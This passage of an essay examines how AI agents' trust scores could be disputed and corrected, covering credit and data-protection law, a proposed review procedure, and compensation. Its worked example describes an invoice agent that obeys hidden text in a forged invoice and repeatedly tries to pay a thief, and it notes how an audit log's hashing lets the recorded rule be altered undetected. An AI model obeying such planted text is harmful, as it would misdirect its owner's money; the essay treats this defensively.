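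Having several scorers would help owners. If two of them disagree about an agent, its owner has a reason to ask both for their evidence, and can keep working with any service that accepts the higher score.

The latest version of Hood's draft gives owners no procedure, binding or optional, for challenging a score. It sets no deadline for correcting an error and has no field for marking a score as disputed. Disputes also aren't among the seven items that Hood leaves for later versions. An error can have drastic consequences, because Hood recommends that services treat an agent with a score of 0.00 as if it no longer existed.

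Agents also differ from borrowers in ways that make disputes harder. An owner may run 50 copies of one agent, and if a detector misreads a phrase they all use, correcting one record leaves 49 wrong. The owner may have replaced the agent's model since the disputed event, in which case nobody can rerun the event on the version involved. A borrower can't easily change identity, but an owner whose agent was wrongly scored 0.30 can register it again and get a newcomer's higher score. A scorer that wants honest owners to dispute errors therefore has to make disputes quicker than re-registering.

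Unlike a missed loan payment, which is a fact about the borrower, a refused request also depends on the operator's policy and detectors, either of which may be wrong. Hood counts the frequency of such violations against an agent, with no exception for those that someone else provoked. The scoring formula may also be secret, since Hood calls it the scorer's "intellectual property and competitive differentiator". If so, an owner could check whether an event happened, but not whether it justified the score.

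Credit bureaus investigate complaints from individuals partly because the law requires it. Whether any law would require an agent scorer to do the same depends on whom the law protects.

### Which laws could reach an agent's score?

Lawmakers didn't write any of these rules with agent scores in mind. The claims below about agents are inferred from the rules as they stood in mid-November 2026 and are not settled law.

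#### US credit reporting

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 is the most complete model. A lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it. The person can dispute an entry, and the agency generally has 30 days to investigate. It must correct or delete anything inaccurate, incomplete or unverifiable. It must also notify any recent recipients of the report that the person asks it to.

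The Act protects individuals and covers reports used for purposes such as personal credit, insurance and employment. Neither the invoice agent nor the wholesaler is an individual, so the Act almost certainly doesn't cover a wrong score for the agent. It might apply if a scorer sold the record of a freelancer's agent to a firm deciding whether to employ the freelancer.

#### EU data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people, not companies. Article 22 in principle forbids decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) considered whether a score is such a decision when somebody else acts on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose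 the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

The court held that producing the score counts as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had warned that any other reading would leave a gap in protection. The agency wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't made a decision, and the lender couldn't explain it because it lacked the information. An agent's owner can face the same problem when a service relies on a score that someone else produced.

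If the owner is a sole trader, the agent's score could count as personal data, and losing access to every service at once could affect the trader significantly. This suggests that the trader could reasonably argue that Article 22 applies to the scorer. A company can't make this argument about its own agent. Article 22 allows automated decisions that a contract requires or that the person has explicitly agreed to, but the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

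A person also has a right to an explanation. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a case in which an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. According to the Austrian court, the information she later received showed very good credit standing, although the profiling had treated her as not creditworthy. The CJEU required an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form that lets the person contest the decision. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

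These rules may change. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on amending the GDPR. Negotiations must wait until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describes a proposed article under which the same data may be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A sole trader might then have rights against the scorer, which knows who owns the agent, but not against a service that receives only the agent's identifier.

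#### EU platform rules

Two EU laws protect companies. The Platform-to-Business Regulation covers businesses that sell to consumers through online marketplaces and similar services. A marketplace that restricts or suspends such a seller must give reasons, and all but small marketplaces must run a free complaints system. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users reasons when they restrict a user's content or account because the content is illegal or breaks their terms. Larger platforms must also accept complaints for at least six months after a decision and can't let software alone decide those complaints.

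Either law might help an online shop whose sales agent loses access to a consumer marketplace. They probably wouldn't help the wholesaler, because its invoice agent pays suppliers through a private gateway and doesn't sell to consumers or post content. A scorer that only supplies a number is unlikely to count as a marketplace or a hosting service.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) proposes repealing the first of these laws, the Platform-to-Business Regulation. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the Council would repeal parts of it. Kennedys' *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal* describes the repeals as consolidating the rules rather than withdrawing protection. An owner who relies on the right to reasons should still check which articles remain in force.

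#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness, to protect the people they affect. According to the Society for Computers & Law, recent changes to the Act were adopted on 29 June 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that high-risk duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

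Scoring an invoice agent isn't one of the listed uses. A fixed formula such as a weighted average may not meet the Act's definition of an AI system either, because the definition requires the system to infer how to produce its output. Both points are inferences. Where the oversight duty does apply, it falls on the system's suppliers and users, and it doesn't by itself give the agent's owner a right of appeal.

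### A minimum correction procedure

A company that owns an agent will mostly have to rely on contracts. Services have some power here, because each one chooses which scorers to recognise. They could refuse scores from any scorer that doesn't follow at least these steps:

1. **Notice.** The scorer tells the owner at once that the score has fallen, and by how much. The service lists the privileges it has withdrawn.
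2. **Events.** The owner receives the time, action and rule for every event that lowered the score.
3. **Evidence.** The owner can show that an event didn't happen, or that it happened but the agent wasn't to blame.
4. **Reviewer.** Somebody who gains nothing from either result decides the case.
5. **Deadline.** The reviewer decides within two working days. After that, the scorer marks the score as disputed, and services let low-risk work resume under supervision unless the agent may be leaking data.
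6. **Correction.** The scorer sends a signed correction to every service that received the wrong score, and each one reconsiders what it did because of it.

The deadline has to be much shorter than the 30 days in US credit law. An agent that handles a hundred invoices per working day would miss more than 2,000 in that time.

Current software could supply part of the second step. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for the company's toolkit, describes a record for reconstructing a decision. It includes the agent's score at the time, the rules the software evaluated and the outcome. By default, the software searches for audit events only within five seconds before or after the decision, so if events over an hour led to a demotion, the record might contain only the last one.

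The field for a human-readable reason is optional. Microsoft also links log entries with cryptographic hashes to reveal tampering, but the hash leaves out the field that names the matching rule. Someone could therefore change which rule is recorded as the basis for a refusal without breaking the chain. Microsoft plans to cover more fields in the next version, but not the one for the matching rule.

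#### The invoice agent's case

Suppose 12 services share a scorer that uses AgentCap's default rule, and a new invoice agent receives the forged invoice on Monday at 10:00. The agent asks three times to pay the thief, and the gate blocks each request. The agent's score falls from 0.8 to 0.274, and all 12 services isolate it.

The notice lists three refused payments to an unknown account. The wholesaler sends the reviewer the original email, including its hidden text, and the supplier's confirmation that its bank details haven't changed. A dishonest owner could forge that email, so the reviewer compares it with the mail server's copy and with the gate's record of where the account number came from.

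The agent did make all three requests and the dispute is about blame, so a procedure limited to factual errors wouldn't help the wholesaler. If the reviewer removes the second and third refusals, which came when the score was already too low for any payment, the score returns to 0.56. The agent can then match invoices again but still can't make payments.

If the reviewer blames only the thief and removes all three, the score returns to 0.8 and payments resume automatically, even though the agent still obeys hidden text. The reviewer should correct the score but keep payments blocked until a repaired version passes a test with the same invoice. Keeping payments blocked also limits what a dishonest owner can gain by planting hidden text in its own invoices as an excuse.

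The last step is the hardest for the scorer because Hood's draft doesn't require scorers to record who has read a score, so the scorer may not know whom to notify. The draft's limits on the age of scores help a little, since a service that follows them would stop using the old score within a day. But if a service responded to the old score by putting the agent on its own block list, a new score won't take the agent off. The wholesaler should therefore keep a list of the services its agent uses and ask each one to confirm that it has restored access.

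### How much can the scorer reveal?

A scorer may object that full reasons help attackers. A thief who learns that a detector caught white text on a white background will try another way of hiding the text. The CJEU suggests telling people how far different data would have changed the result, but this can also help attackers. For example, the scorer might reveal that the invoice agent would have stayed out of isolation after two refusals, and a dishonest owner would then know how many refusals the agent can have without being isolated.

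This is a good reason to protect the detector's workings, but a poor one for hiding the events. The agent's owner can usually find out which requests the software refused, so secrecy about them mainly hurts an honest owner who needs the scorer's version in order to answer it. The scorer can disclose different amounts to different people:

| Who | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The owner | The events, the general reason for each, the change in score and the privileges lost |
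| The independent reviewer | The detector's output, the formula, its weights and the thresholds as well, in confidence |
| A court or regulator with power over the case | Everything, including what the scorer claims is a trade secret |
| The public | Yearly totals of demotions, disputes and reversals |

The court's role follows the Austrian case, which requires a company that claims trade secrecy to give the information to the authority or court. The authority or court then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that always put trade secrets first. Extending this approach to company-owned agents would take a contract or a new law.

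An owner can't rebut evidence it never sees, so a second reviewer should confirm any demotion that rests mainly on confidential evidence. The scorer should limit repeat disputes about the same event, because an attacker could use the answers to work out the scoring formula.

### Who pays for a wrongful demotion?

Correcting a score doesn't compensate the wholesaler for lost work. Its contract with the operator may provide compensation or exclude it, and without a contract the wholesaler would need another legal claim against the scorer. The GDPR allows compensation for breaches, but presumably that doesn't help a company whose agent's score isn't personal data. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 8 December 2026, but it compensates individuals for harm such as injury or damaged property and doesn't cover a company's losses from idle agents.

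An owner could also sue for defamation. In 1976 the US credit agency Dun & Bradstreet wrongly told five subscribers that Greenmoss Builders, a Vermont contractor, had filed for bankruptcy. It later sent them a correction but refused to tell Greenmoss who the subscribers were. A jury awarded the contractor $350,000, and the US Supreme Court let the award stand in 1985. An agent's owner would probably find it harder to win, because a low score is closer to an opinion about software than to a false statement about a company. The owner would have a stronger case if the scorer had reported a theft that never happened.

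Contracts can settle the matter more cheaply. The scorer should pay when it records a false event or misses the deadline, and a service should pay when it ignores a correction. If each agent suffers one such error a year, and each error costs the owner €200, full compensation adds about €17 to the scorer's monthly fee per agent. A scorer with a worse detector would have to charge more. But a scorer that pays for false demotions but not for missed thefts has a reason to demote too few agents, so it should pay part of the loss from both kinds of error.

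Nobody should owe compensation for a prompt demotion that was reasonable on the evidence at the time, because that risk would make scorers hesitate when speed matters most. In the invoice agent's case, the wholesaler would cover the cost of making payments by hand until it repaired the agent. The scorer would cover the cost of matching invoices by hand if the review ran past its two days and the services kept the agent from matching them because the scorer hadn't marked the score as disputed.
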